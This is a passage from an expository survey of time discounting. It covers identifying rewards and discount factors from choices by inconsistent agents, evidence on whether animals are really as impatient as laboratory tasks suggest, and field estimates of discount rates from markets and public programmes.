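An analyst needs only the agent's weights to model a single choice, but for a series of choices must also decide what the agent expects its later self to do. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with the example of a gym. The agent can buy a membership for a reward of −1 or go home for 0. A member can then exercise, which gives −16 immediately and 30 one step later, or go home for 0.

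With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so it looks better than going home. For someone who has already joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Three kinds of agent deal with this conflict differently:

| Agent | What it assumes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | It will follow its current plan | Buys the membership, then goes home |
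| Sophisticated | It will go home after joining | Goes home without joining |
| Resolute | It can hold itself to its first plan | Buys the membership and exercises |

All three agents have the same rewards and the same k. An observer who knew the rewards but assumed exponential discounting would conclude that the sophisticated agent has a γ below 0.59 and the resolute one a γ above 0.59. No γ would fit the naive agent, because an exponential discounter never pays for a membership it will not use.

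Resolute agents cause a further problem for the observer, because their choice in a state can depend on when they arrive. Suppose an agent with k = 1 can have 2 immediately or 3 one step later. If it starts there, it takes the 2, because the delayed 3 is worth only 3/2. If it made its plan two steps earlier, it compared 2/3 with 3/4 and chose the 3. A record that leaves out the arrival time would make this agent look inconsistent or noisy.

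Sophisticated agents may not have a unique policy. Their best choice now depends on what they will do later, and a later self can be indifferent between options that matter a great deal to the earlier self. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov prove that a present-biased sophisticated agent with noisy choices always has a stationary strategy in a problem with no final period, but there may be several. The same rewards and discount factors could then lead to different behaviour.

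Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman included models of naive and sophisticated agents in an algorithm for inferring preferences. In one example, someone walking to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the shop was closer to where they started. A person who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to the closer branch. The choice makes sense for a naive hyperbolic agent that prefers the café but gives in when doughnuts are near. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences would take a longer route to avoid the shop. People shown such routes also gave temptation as one explanation.

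Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl tried to infer the discount function itself in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022). They worked in continuous time, derived an equation for the best policy under any discount function, and used it to recover properties of that function from simulated decisions. Skalse and Abate note that neither paper establishes in general how much can be inferred about the reward from an agent's choices.

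### What inconsistent agents leave unidentified

Skalse and Abate assume the observer knows the transition probabilities, the amount of choice noise, the discount function and which of the three types the agent is. The agent follows a soft choice rule, and every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, so no state can occur twice in an episode.

Under these assumptions, the choices of a naive or sophisticated agent determine its reward up to a version of potential shaping, as an exponential agent's do. Problems arise when the observer uses the learned reward with a different discount function.

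Suppose a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 can end the episode now or walk down a corridor. If we add 1 to the reward for ending it and 3 to the reward two steps down the corridor, the agent gives the 3 a weight of 1/3, so both options improve by 1 and its choices stay the same. For an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, the corridor improves by 2.43 and ending the episode improves by only 1. Multiplying both additions by a large enough positive or negative number can therefore reverse which option is best for the exponential agent, without changing the hyperbolic agent's behavior.

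Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove that whenever two discount functions differ at some delay that can occur, there is an environment in which the behaviour under one does not determine the behaviour under the other. They also prove that this is true of nearly all environments of the kind they study if the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. For the agent with k = 1, those weights differ for every γ except 0.5. From these two theorems, they conclude that IRL generally cannot identify the correct optimal policy for non-exponential agents.

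This conclusion depends on what "correct" means. Both theorems also apply to two exponential agents, for example with γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, so hyperbolic discounting is not the source of the ambiguity. If the observed agent is exponential, the analyst can avoid the ambiguity by planning with the agent's own γ. But if the agent is a naive hyperbolic discounter, planning with its own discount function and type only reproduces its behaviour, including the unused gym membership. An analyst who wants to help has to choose another standard of correctness, and the learned reward may be wrong under that standard.

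There is a case for using a γ close to 1 as that standard. Skalse and Abate show that a hyperbolic agent considering a choice far enough in advance prefers the policy with the larger undiscounted total reward. An exponential agent with γ close enough to 1 does the same. In the gym example, joining and exercising has an undiscounted total of 13, so both agents would favour it. But this only helps an analyst who already knows the rewards.

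The theorems also have limits. They allow any reward function, so a single known reward could rule out the alternatives. They concern one environment at a time and exclude problems in which a state can recur within an episode, such as deciding every week whether to exercise.

The proof of the broader theorem is incomplete for resolute agents, which Skalse and Abate say are covered by "analogous reasoning". The proof adds 1 to the reward for entering a certain state and, with k = 1, subtracts 2 on the next step. These changes cancel if the agent enters the state on its first step, because the next step has a weight of 1/2. If a resolute agent enters one step later, its original plan gives the 1 a weight of 1/2 and the 2 a weight of 1/3, so it gains 1/2 and loses 2/3. Its choices could therefore reveal the change, so the same construction does not work for resolute agents.

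In another respect the problem is wider than the theorems show. They do not cover an observer who keeps the agent's discount function and only wants to know what a resolute version of the agent would do. The gym example shows that this can fail too. With σ = 1, the naive agent buys a membership 73% of the time and, once it has joined, exercises 27% of the time. Two sets of rewards produce exactly these figures:

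| | Buying | Exercising | Benefit afterwards | What a resolute agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit but gives in | −1 | −16 | 30 | Buy and exercise |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | Buy and go home |

So even an observer who knows the agent's k and knows that it is naive can't tell whether it would be better off exercising.

### Separating present bias from long-run discounting

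A model with present bias has two unknowns, b and γ, while the exponential model has only γ. Choices alone cannot reveal the unknowns in either model. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov therefore use exclusion restrictions, but with present bias they need at least two.

A small example with three years shows how this works. Each year, a driver either keeps a car or replaces it, and the choice noise is σ = 1. Replacing it has a reward of zero and guarantees a good car next year. If the driver keeps a good car, it is worn next year with probability 0.3, and a worn car that the driver keeps stays worn. The two exclusion restrictions are that keeping the car brings the same reward whether it is good or worn in year 1, and likewise in year 2. Its condition affects the reward directly only in year 3. The driver is sophisticated and makes these choices:

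| Year | Keeps a good car | Keeps a worn car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.89% | 65.34% |
| 2 | 65.86% | 46.44% |
| 3 | 88.08% | 26.89% |

1. Year 3 has no future. The replacement rates are 73.11% for a worn car and 11.92% for a good one, so a good car is worth log(0.7311/0.1192), or 1.81, more than a worn one.
2. In year 2, the log odds of keeping the car are 0.80 higher for a good car. The current reward is the same, so this gap reflects only next year's prospects. Keeping a worn car raises the chance of having a worn car next year by 1, and keeping a good one raises it by 0.3. The gap is therefore bγ × 0.7 × 1.81, which gives bγ = 0.63.
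3. In year 1, the gap is 0.256. Dividing by 0.63 × 0.7 shows that the driver now expects a good car in year 2 to be worth 0.58 more than a worn one. But the replacement rates in year 2 show that the driver will then value the difference at only 0.45.
4. The two values differ because, in year 1, the driver discounts year 3 relative to year 2 by γ, whereas in year 2 the driver will discount it by bγ. Given the driver's actual choices in year 2, a worn car is 0.267 more likely than a good one to lead to a worn car in year 3. So 0.13 = (γ − 0.63) × 0.267 × 1.81, which gives γ = 0.90 and b = 0.70.

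With only years 2 and 3, the observer would learn bγ but neither b nor γ separately. With more than three years, several pairs of values may fit. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov show that, apart from some special cases, the number of pairs is at most the number of periods left after one restriction applies times the number left after the other. In a problem with J states and no final period, the number of pairs is at most J².

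The information about b is also weak. An exponential driver with γ = 0.63 would make the gap in year 1 0.199 instead of 0.256, so the observer has to measure a small difference precisely. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov simulated a three-period problem with a million agents, b = 0.80 and γ = 0.50. Across 100 samples, the estimates of the product bγ were fairly precise, but the separate estimates of b and γ were spread along the curve where their product is about 0.40. They also applied the method to margarine purchases, where the price of a rival brand may change a household's prospects without changing how much it enjoys the brand it buys. They found 3,400 potentially useful pairs of states, but the version of the paper released in July 2025 omits the estimates because the data were no longer accessible.

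Tsubota uses changes in choices over time instead. Rewards and transition probabilities must stay constant, the agent must be sophisticated, and the analyst must know enough pairs of actions and states that have equal rewards. With J states and at least 3J − 1 dates (14 dates for five states), choices that vary enough then determine a single b and a single γ.

However, the July 2022 draft of this proof contains a mistake. It treats the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities as the difference in value between the two actions, which is correct within one state but not generally between states. The argument therefore works only for actions with equal rewards in the same state, which are much less common than the draft suggests.

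Tsubota's simulations do not rely on that step, because they estimate everything by maximum likelihood with a simple formula for the reward. With 16 dates and a true γ of 0.90 and b of 0.85, the results were:

| Agents | Mean estimate of γ (standard error) | Mean estimate of b (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.819 (0.288) | 0.795 (0.302) |
| 10,000 | 0.890 (0.152) | 0.830 (0.197) |

Even with 10,000 agents, a typical sample could not rule out b = 1, which means no present bias. The reward estimates were much more precise, although the search started within 5% of the true reward parameters.

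An analyst may estimate the discount factor γ more accurately by ignoring present bias, even when it exists. Liu and Lin adapted Tsubota's method and compared it with an exponential model on simulated agents with a present-bias factor b of 0.70 and a γ of 0.80. With a million sample paths, estimating b reduced the average bias in γ from 0.049 to 0.034. But the estimates varied more between samples, so the typical error rose from 0.083 to 0.109.

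The exponential model's estimate was close to the long-run γ in this case, but in the simulation by Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov it was 0.40, the product of b and γ. An analyst who fits a single discount factor to a present-biased agent therefore can't assume that it measures either γ or the product.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest looking for more direct evidence, such as people paying to restrict their own future choices. In the gym example, the sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 at the start for a contract that forced it to exercise after joining. An exponential agent would pay nothing, whatever its γ. The naive agent would also pay nothing, because it expects to exercise anyway, so a lack of demand for commitment does not show that someone's preferences are consistent.

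## Whether animals are as impatient as laboratory tests suggest

Researchers usually estimate an animal's patience from a smaller-sooner/larger-later task, in which the animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later, over hundreds or thousands of trials. The results suggest extreme impatience. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, for example, three monkeys discounted at rates equivalent to a γ of about 0.80, 0.84 and 0.90 per second, so a reward lost half its value in three to six seconds.

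An animal with a discount factor of γ = 0.8 per second probably could not survive, because it would value food a minute away at less than two millionths of its full value. Yet wild animals store food, stalk prey and travel long distances to good feeding sites. Either animals are much more patient in the wild, or the laboratory task measures something other than patience.

### The wait after the reward

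If a new trial began as soon as the animal got its reward, choosing the smaller reward would let it fit more trials into a session. That could be the best strategy even for a patient animal. Experimenters therefore often add a wait after the reward, called a post-reward delay, which makes every trial equally long.

Suppose each trial lasts ten seconds and the animal can have 2 units of juice after one second or 3 units after four:

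| | 2 units after 1 s | 3 units after 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Wait after the reward | 9 s | 6 s |
| Juice per second over the whole trial | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Juice per second up to the reward | 2 | 0.75 |

An animal that wants as much juice as possible should always choose the 3 units. But if it ignores the post-reward delay, it compares 2 units per second with 0.75 and chooses the 2 units, even though it has no preference for early rewards.

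An animal can choose the smaller reward even if it only partly ignores the delay after each reward. Suppose it assumes that the same wait of w seconds follows either reward. It then compares 2/(1+w) with 3/(4+w) and chooses the smaller reward whenever w is below 5, although the true waits are nine seconds after the smaller reward and six after the larger.

This mistake produces the same choices as hyperbolic discounting. Dividing a reward r by t + w ranks options the same way as dividing it by 1 + t/w, which is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/w. An estimate of k = 0.5 per second could therefore come from an animal that discounts steeply, or from one that doesn't discount but thinks the wait after each reward lasts two seconds.

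*Rationalizing Decision-Making* (Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler, 2014) traces one explanation for the mistake to Kacelnik and Bateson, who proposed in 1996 that the arrival of a reward triggers learning. On this account, the animal connects the reward with what came before it, which is usually what caused it, but does not learn that the wait after the reward is long for one option and short for the other. This may matter little in the wild, where animals rarely choose between options with different delays after the food.

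### Showing monkeys the wait

Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010) tested this explanation in *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys* by making the post-reward delay visible. Two monkeys chose between bars on a screen by looking at them. A coloured stripe across each bar showed the size of the reward, and the length of bar above the stripe showed the delay before the reward. After the monkey chose, the bar shrank from the top, and juice arrived when it reached the stripe. In the standard version, the screen then went blank until the next trial. In the cued version, the rest of the bar kept shrinking, so the monkey could see how much longer it had to wait for the next trial.

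Without the cue, the monkeys' estimated k values were 0.48 and 0.22 per second, so a reward lost half its value in about two to five seconds. With the cue, this took about 10 to 20 seconds. The monkeys became impatient again when the experimenters removed the cue, so extra practice is unlikely to explain the change.

The cue had no clear effect when the experimenters alternated cued and uncued blocks within a session. The monkeys became more patient only when they had the cue for whole sessions. Pearson and colleagues conclude that the cue helps monkeys learn which waits belong to which choices, and that having the information on a given trial isn't enough. They also consider another explanation, that monkeys facing many different choices may simplify the task by picking the larger reward unless the delays are very short. That rule would make them look patient without showing that they understood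 the delays.

The monkeys also had little to gain from learning about the post-reward delay. Even without the cue, they earned 89% and 92% of the available juice, compared with 96% and 93% in the fully cued version.

Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden followed this up in 2013 with three experiments that did not show the post-reward delay, which Namboodiri and colleagues describe:

- They shuffled the post-reward delays at random between the two options. The monkeys' choices did not change, so they had apparently not learned which delay followed which option.
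- They gave a small, equal reward at the end of the post-reward delay for both options. The monkeys then chose the larger reward more often, as one would expect if learning depends on rewards.
- They used the same post-reward delay for both options and varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. The monkeys looked more patient when it was longer, but always behaved as if it were shorter than it was.

The shuffling experiment is the most direct evidence that monkeys don't connect these delays with their choices. The experiment with equal delays is less decisive, because an animal that discounts but considers later trials would also change its choices. In the earlier example, an animal with γ = 0.95 per second would choose the 2 units if the next trial began immediately after the reward, but the 3 units if a ten-second wait followed either reward. A discounter would make the same choice in both cases only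 if it ignored later trials.

*Time discounting and time preference in animals*, a critical review, concludes that there is very little evidence that animals' choices in these tests show impulsiveness. According to the review, animals may discount only weakly, or even maximise their long-run reward, but fail to take full account of the wait after each reward.

### When to leave a patch

Ecologists study patience with a different choice. An animal feeds at a patch, such as a berry bush, where each mouthful takes more effort to find or brings less food than the last. Moving to a fresh patch takes time and brings no food. According to the *marginal value theorem*, an animal gets the most food per second in the long run if it leaves when staying would bring food more slowly than the average rate over the whole cycle of travelling and feeding.

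Suppose a patch gives 10, 8, 6, 4 and then 2 units before running out. Each harvest takes two seconds, with the food arriving at the end, and travel to the next patch takes five seconds.

| Harvests before leaving | Total food | Total time | Food per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 9 s | 2.00 |
| 3 | 24 | 11 s | 2.18 |
| 4 | 28 | 13 s | 2.15 |
| 5 | 30 | 15 s | 2.00 |

The animal should leave after three harvests, because a fourth would bring 4 units in two seconds, or 2 per second, which is below the average of 2.18. If travel took ten seconds instead of five, the best average would be 1.56 per second, and the animal should stay for the fourth.

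An animal that discounts should stay longer than this, because leaving means giving up food now for more food later. With γ = 0.7 per second, the animal would take all five harvests before leaving. Ecologists call staying too long *overharvesting*.

### Patient foragers, impatient choosers

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, gave four rhesus monkeys both tasks in the same sessions. Each monkey made about 500 choices in a patch task, then 200 smaller-sooner/larger-later choices, then more patch choices until it had received its juice for the day. In the patch task, a monkey that stayed got juice after 0.6 seconds. The amount started at 333 microlitres and fell by about 22 each time. A monkey that left had to wait 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the session, for a full patch.

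In the smaller-sooner/larger-later task, the monkeys' k ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so rewards lost half their value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. Blanchard and Hayden used each monkey's k to predict when it would leave a patch, taking future patches into account. All four left much earlier than predicted. The marginal value theorem, which has no parameters to adjust, predicted every monkey's leaving times better. With extreme cases removed, three monkeys stayed slightly too long and the fourth left at close to the best time.

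The comparison between the two predictions is slightly uneven because Blanchard and Hayden measured departures from the marginal value theorem by the loss in juice per second, which changes little near the best leaving time. In the example above, a fourth harvest reduces the average by only about 1%. They expressed both measures in standard deviations, but this may not fully correct the problem. The finding that all four monkeys left earlier than their own k predicted does not depend on the comparison.

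Blanchard and Hayden also tested whether a monkey that discounted more steeply on a given day stayed longer in patches that day. The correlation was not significant in any monkey, and it was negative in two and positive in the other two. This is weaker evidence, since each monkey had only 12 to 30 sessions. If a monkey's patience hardly changed from day to day, most of the variation in its estimated k would be noise, and no correlation would appear even if both tasks measured the same thing.

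They conclude that the patch task is the better measure of patience, partly because it resembles problems that monkeys evolved to solve. It is also possible that neither task measures a general trait. Because k differed so much between the two tasks in the same session, it cannot safely be used to predict behaviour in a third.

### Saving the best for last

In another experiment, monkeys seemed to prefer later rewards. Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (*Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, 2014) gave three monkeys five squirts of juice, half a second apart. Each monkey could then repeat the sequence or take a familiar alternative with five equal squirts. The experimenters varied the alternative to estimate how much each sequence was worth to the monkey.

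The monkeys valued the rising sequence of squirts 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 more than five equal squirts of 3.2, and valued the equal squirts more than the falling sequence 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, although all three sequences add up to 16. They even preferred a single squirt of 8 at the end of the sequence to the same squirt at the beginning. A discount factor γ would have to be above 1 to fit these preferences.

But discounting cannot be the whole explanation, whatever the value of γ. The monkeys also valued 2, 2, 2, 8 more than 2, 2, 2, 8, 1, which is the same sequence with an extra squirt at the end. Any positive weight on that squirt would make the longer sequence better.

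Memory is a more likely explanation, because the monkeys chose just after experiencing the sequence, when its end was most recent. People's judgements of past experiences also depend heavily on how they end. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how patient monkeys are, but it shows that the order of rewards can affect their choices in ways a discount factor can't describe.

### Rats that overharvest

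*Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) challenges the view that animals are patient foragers. The rats could press a lever for sugar water, getting less with each press, or poke their noses into a port to travel to a new patch. One group of eight rats did four foraging experiments. Another eight did a fifth, then a task in which they chose between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later.

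| Change in the foraging task | Best response for long-run reward | What the rats did |
|---|---|---|
| Travel took 30 s instead of 10 s | Stay longer | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| Rewards shrank twice as fast | Leave earlier | Left 2.6 harvests earlier |
| All rewards and delays doubled | No change | Stayed 1.9 harvests longer |
| 3 s of waiting moved from after the reward to before it | No change | Left 2.3 harvests earlier |
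| Wait after the reward was 12 s instead of 3 s | Leave earlier | Left 1.4 harvests earlier |

The rats responded to travel time and to shrinking rewards in the right direction, but they overharvested. In the travel experiment, they made an average of 3.4 harvests too many.

Kane and colleagues considered four explanations. Rats might dislike leaving a patch, or larger rewards might bring diminishing returns, but neither explains why it made a difference whether three seconds of waiting came before or after the reward. Discounting could explain it, and so could misjudging time, if rats underestimate the wait after a reward or overestimate the wait before it.

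To separate the last two, Kane and colleagues looked at the longer post-reward delay. A rat that underestimates this delay should overharvest more when the delay is longer, but the difference was small (0.34 harvests) and not significant. They take this as evidence against misjudged time. But they also predicted that discounting rats would overharvest more with the longer delay, so the result does not favour discounting either. With only eight rats, this is also weak evidence that there was no difference.

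In the smaller-sooner/larger-later task, the rats chose between 40 microlitres after one second and up to 120 microlitres after as long as six seconds. In one version, a longer delay before the reward lengthened the whole trial. In the other, a shorter wait after the reward offset the longer delay, so the delay did not affect reward per second. An animal that maximised its long-run reward would ignore the delay in the second version. The rats still responded to it, but about a third less strongly than in the first, so they had learned something about the post-reward delay, unlike the monkeys in the shuffling experiment.

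### Choosing between the models

The main evidence for discounting comes from fitting models to the rats' choices. Kane and colleagues' method is close to dynamic discrete choice with known rewards. They knew the volumes of sugar water and the delays, calculated the best policy for each candidate set of parameters, added noise, and looked for the parameters that best matched each rat's choices.

The best model gave a reward at delay t the weight

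ωγ₁ᵗ + (1−ω)γ₂ᵗ

where γ₁ is a low discount factor, γ₂ a higher one, and ω sets the balance between them. Kane and colleagues call this quasi-hyperbolic discounting, but it is the average of two exponential discounters described in the previous section, not the present-bias model that economists usually mean by the term. It had the best score on the foraging experiments combined and on the smaller-sooner/larger-later task, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Ordinary hyperbolic discounting came third in the foraging experiments and second in the other task.

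They then tested whether parameters fitted to a rat's choices in one task could predict its choices in the other. For three of the eight rats, parameters from the foraging task predicted held-out smaller-sooner/larger-later choices better than parameters fitted to those choices did. Parameters from the smaller-sooner/larger-later task predicted foraging less well than the foraging parameters did for all eight rats, and they predicted less overharvesting than the rats showed. The rats were thus more impatient when foraging than their other choices suggested. The opposite was true of Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys, whose smaller-sooner/larger-later parameters had predicted far more overharvesting than the monkeys showed.

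The same kind of model describes rats in both tasks, but this doesn't establish that each rat has one level of patience. A correlation between the tasks would be better evidence. At a reviewer's request, Kane and colleagues tested for one and found a correlation of 0.61 between the effects of the post-reward delay in the two tasks, which was not significant (p = 0.11). They noted that with only eight rats, the correlation would have had to be at least about 0.83 to have a good chance of being detected.

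The same reviewer objected that Kane and colleagues had tested only a few ways in which rats might misjudge time. The researchers accepted that others could contribute. Their results are stronger evidence against the simplest versions of the misjudged-time explanation than against the explanation in general.

### Misjudged time and its critics

*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* attributes animals' underestimates of the wait after a reward to limited attention. On this account, animals track events more precisely when they can control the outcome. They can benefit from precision before the reward, but afterwards they can only wait, so their sense of the delay becomes vaguer and they underestimate it. The model reproduces the underestimates from the 2013 experiments.

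Namboodiri and colleagues doubt that misjudged time fully explains those underestimates. Animals time intervals from milliseconds to minutes quite accurately in many other tasks, and earlier studies had not found such a clear effect of the time between trials. The attention account could explain the difference in accuracy, because animals are rewarded for good timing in those tasks but not for timing the post-reward delay.

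Their own theory is that animals maximise reward per second over a limited window, which includes the recent past as well as the delay to the next reward. If the window reaches back T seconds and the animal has been earning a units per second, a reward r after t seconds is worth

(r − at) / (1 + t/T)

The term *at* is what the animal would expect to earn elsewhere while waiting. With *a* = 0.2 and *T* = 20, the 2 units after one second are worth 1.71 and the 3 units after four seconds are worth 1.83, so the animal waits. With *T* = 5, they are worth 1.50 and 1.22, so it takes the smaller reward. If the animal has earned nothing recently, *a* is 0 and the formula is hyperbolic discounting with *k* = 1/*T*, so an animal with a short window *T* looks impatient.

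When Namboodiri reviewed the rat study, he argued that a version of this theory could also explain its main findings, at least qualitatively. He acknowledged that Carter and Redish had falsified the simplest version in 2016. The version he proposed has three free parameters, including one for how much of the post-reward delay the animal takes into account, so it would need a quantitative test against the models Kane and colleagues fitted.

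### Inferring rewards from animals' paths

The dispute matters for IRL on animals because laboratory estimates are an obvious but risky source for the γ an analyst assumes. Suppose an animal leaves 1 unit of food behind and walks ten seconds to a better site. If γ is 0.8 per second, the food there must be worth more than 9.3 units. If γ is 0.99, it only has to be worth more than 1.1. An analyst who used the lower γ for a patient forager would greatly overestimate how much it values the better site.

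Competition can distort estimates of γ based on animals' own movements, such as Zheng's estimates for vervet monkeys. A monkey competing for food may expect a rival to reach it first, so its estimated γ could be lower than that of an equally patient monkey foraging alone.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Pearson and colleagues showed their monkeys the post-reward delay but did not test them in a patch task. Kane and colleagues tested rats in both tasks but did not show them this delay. An experiment that combined the cue with both tasks could start with three versions of the ten-second example. The first is the standard task without a cue, the second adds a cue for the post-reward delay, and the third keeps the cue but shortens the delay after the smaller reward from nine seconds to three. In the third version, the smaller reward brings 0.5 units per second and the larger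 one still brings 0.3.

| Type of animal | No cue | Cue | Cue and a shorter wait after the smaller reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts steeply (γ = 0.8 per second) | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Maximises reward per second but ignores waits without a cue | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
| Maximises reward per second and knows all the waits | Larger | Larger | Smaller |
| Picks the larger reward whenever it sees the cue | Smaller | Larger | Larger |

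The third version is needed because the cue might simply make animals favour larger rewards, which is Pearson and colleagues' alternative explanation. Each version should run for whole sessions, since alternating blocks had little effect on the monkeys. Testing the same animals in a patch task would then show whether correcting their mistakes about time also makes the estimates of their patience agree between tasks.

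An animal that maximises reward over a short window would still be hard to distinguish from a discounter, because it too could choose the smaller reward in all three versions. Giving the animal free juice before the choices could help distinguish them. With T = 20, raising its recent earnings from 0.2 to 0.5 units per second lowers the value of the 2 units from 1.71 to 1.43 and the value of the 3 units from 1.83 to 0.83. The animal therefore switches to the smaller reward. A discounter with a fixed γ would not change its choice, provided the free juice did not make it less thirsty.

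## What people's choices in markets and public programmes show

Researchers also test people's patience by offering them a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, usually in money. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues concluded in *Measuring Time Preferences* (2016) that factors other than time preference partly drive these choices. Access to credit could be one. Someone who can borrow at 5% a year should wait for the larger payment whenever waiting earns more than 5% a year, however impatient they are, because they can spend borrowed money in the meantime.

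Economists have also estimated discount factors from decisions people make outside the laboratory. In all of these studies, people respond to future costs and benefits, but the implied annual discount rates range from almost zero to about 24,000%.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) analysed ten years of monthly records on 104 of the buses that Harold Zurcher maintained in Madison, Wisconsin. He assumed that running costs rose linearly with mileage and compared a myopic model (γ = 0) with a farsighted one (γ = 0.9999 per month, equivalent to an interest rate of about 0.1% a year).

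The farsighted model fitted significantly better. If Zurcher had been myopic, a gap in fit this large would have arisen by chance about 4 times in 10,000. (One of Rust's tables gives this probability as 0.0035, but the test statistic beside it implies 0.00035.) Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected an error in how the original program rounded mileage after a replacement and reached the same conclusion.

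However, the advantage of the farsighted model disappears when the cost formula is more flexible. The table shows the log-likelihood of Zurcher's choices, where a higher (less negative) number means a better fit:

| Assumed shape of running costs | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −306.6 | −300.3 |
| Quadratic | −299.3 | −297.9 |
| Cubic | −296.4 | −296.5 |
| Any shape | −261.6 | −261.6 |

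These real data illustrate the theorem about unrestricted rewards. Another reason Rust rejected γ = 0 was that it implies implausible costs. Using the $9,499 cost of an engine replacement in the newer buses to convert the estimates into dollars, Rust found that monthly running costs in the farsighted model rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles. The same calculation for the myopic model gives about $126. A bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would then cost over $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, so a replacement would pay for itself in about six weeks.

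Even with the straight line, the data could not show how farsighted Zurcher was. A γ of 0.98 per month, or a discount rate of 27% a year, fitted about as well as 0.9999. In the model, Zurcher puts off replacements if γ is lower or if engines cost more, so a lower γ combined with a lower engine cost can predict much the same behaviour. Zurcher was also spending the bus company's money, and may have been more or less patient with his own.

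### Prescriptions and the "donut hole"

Medicare Part D covers prescription drugs for older Americans. Under the standard plan in 2008, patients paid full price for their first $275 of drugs each year, then 25% until total spending reached $2,510. After that they entered a gap, the "donut hole", where they paid full price again until total spending reached $5,726. Above that they paid about 7%. The spending total reset every January.

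A prescription in the 25% range can therefore have a delayed cost. Suppose a patient is sure to reach the gap in twelve weeks. A $100 prescription costs $25 now, but it also uses up $100 of the cheaper coverage, so the patient will pay an extra $75 later. The effective price is $25 for a patient with γ = 0 and about $99 for one who discounts at 5% a year.

Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf (2015), in *The Response of Drug Expenditure to Nonlinear Contract Design*, studied about 1.7 million patients between 2007 and 2009. Among those whose spending for the year ended within $200 of the start of the coverage gap, 84.6% bought a drug in December, compared with a predicted 92.3% without the gap. Purchases also fell in earlier months, even among people who were not yet close to the gap.

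The 2013 version of the study used birthdays as a further test. People become eligible at 65, so their month of birth affects how long their first contract lasts. Someone who joins in October has less time to reach the gap before January than someone who joins in February, although both pay the same price at first. Drug use responded to the resulting difference in future prices.

To estimate γ, Einav and colleagues modelled a weekly decision about whether to fill a prescription. Because the year has a known end, they could infer how patients weigh their health against money from choices in the last week, and then infer γ from earlier choices. Their estimate was 0.961 per week, which compounds to 0.13 over a year, an annual discount rate of about 690%. The patient in the example would treat the $100 prescription as if it cost $72.

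Einav and colleagues say that this estimate reflects how well patients understand their contract and whether they have the cash to act on it, as well as discounting. The main model also leaves out what happens after December, when some patients made the purchases they had put off. If the model allows for this, it predicts that closing the gap would raise drug spending by as little as $45 per person each year, instead of $150. A good fit to the data is also not enough to validate the model. The same economists later showed in *Bunching at the Kink* (2016) that different models can match the cluster of patients around the start of the gap but make very different predictions about other contracts.

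### Rationing phone minutes

In November 2004, a Chinese phone company offered a randomly selected group of customers a plan with a monthly fee, an allowance of free minutes and a charge for each extra minute. Until then, they had paid by the minute. *Determining Consumers' Discount Rates with Field Studies* (Yao, Mela and colleagues, 2012) used the change to separate the value of calls from the discount factor, γ.

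Under the old pricing, a call today did not affect the price of a call next week, so usage showed how much customers valued calls. Under the new plan, a call early in the month could use up a free minute that the customer would want later. Customers cut back on calls as they approached their allowance, but those who had already passed it did not.

The estimated γ was 0.90 per week, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.78 to 0.97. A customer with this γ values one minute now as much as a minute and a half at the end of the month. Over a year, this γ compounds to 0.004. Even 0.97, the top of the interval, compounds to 0.21, an annual discount rate of almost 390%.

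The key assumption is that customers valued calls the same way before and after the switch. The detailed call records cover only January 2005, so any reason to make more calls early that month could look like impatience. Customers also had to keep track of their minutes. *Cellular Service Demand*, a study of American students' phone use, describes an agreement committing US carriers to alert customers when they exceeded their allowance. Customers who need such an alert may use up their minutes early because they have lost count.

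### Solar panels in Flanders

Households that install solar panels pay most of the cost at once and receive the benefits over many years. In Flanders, the government guaranteed a price for certificates that households earned by producing electricity. In 2006, new adopters could expect €450 per megawatt-hour for 20 years. By the end of 2012, the guarantee had fallen to €90 for 10 years. The government announced the changes in advance, and they applied only to new adopters. De Groote and Verboven (2019), in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*, compared how households responded to these changes in future payments with how they responded to the upfront price.

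One study of household solar panels estimated γ at 0.9884 per month, a rate of 15% a year after inflation, when the market rate was about 3%. Households were willing to pay only about €0.50 upfront for benefits worth €1 at the market rate. Almost all the information about γ came from how households valued the panels' benefits, and very little came from their decisions about whether to wait for a better deal. In a later study, Kearns also estimates households' γ from differences between installation prices and long-term incentives for solar panels.

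The 15% estimate depends on what households believed. De Groote and Verboven assumed that households trusted the government to pay for the full period. The estimate would have been close to the market rate if households had expected the payments to stop after five years, or if they had mostly ignored benefits after the panels' payback date, which advertisements often quote. Shorter panel lifetimes could not plausibly explain the result, because the panels would have to last five years or less.

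The policy conclusion is the same whether households are impatient or distrustful, because either kind would prefer the money now. De Groote and Verboven calculated that paying the subsidy upfront would have led to the same number of installations for €1.87 billion instead of €3.79 billion.

### Petrol points and textbooks

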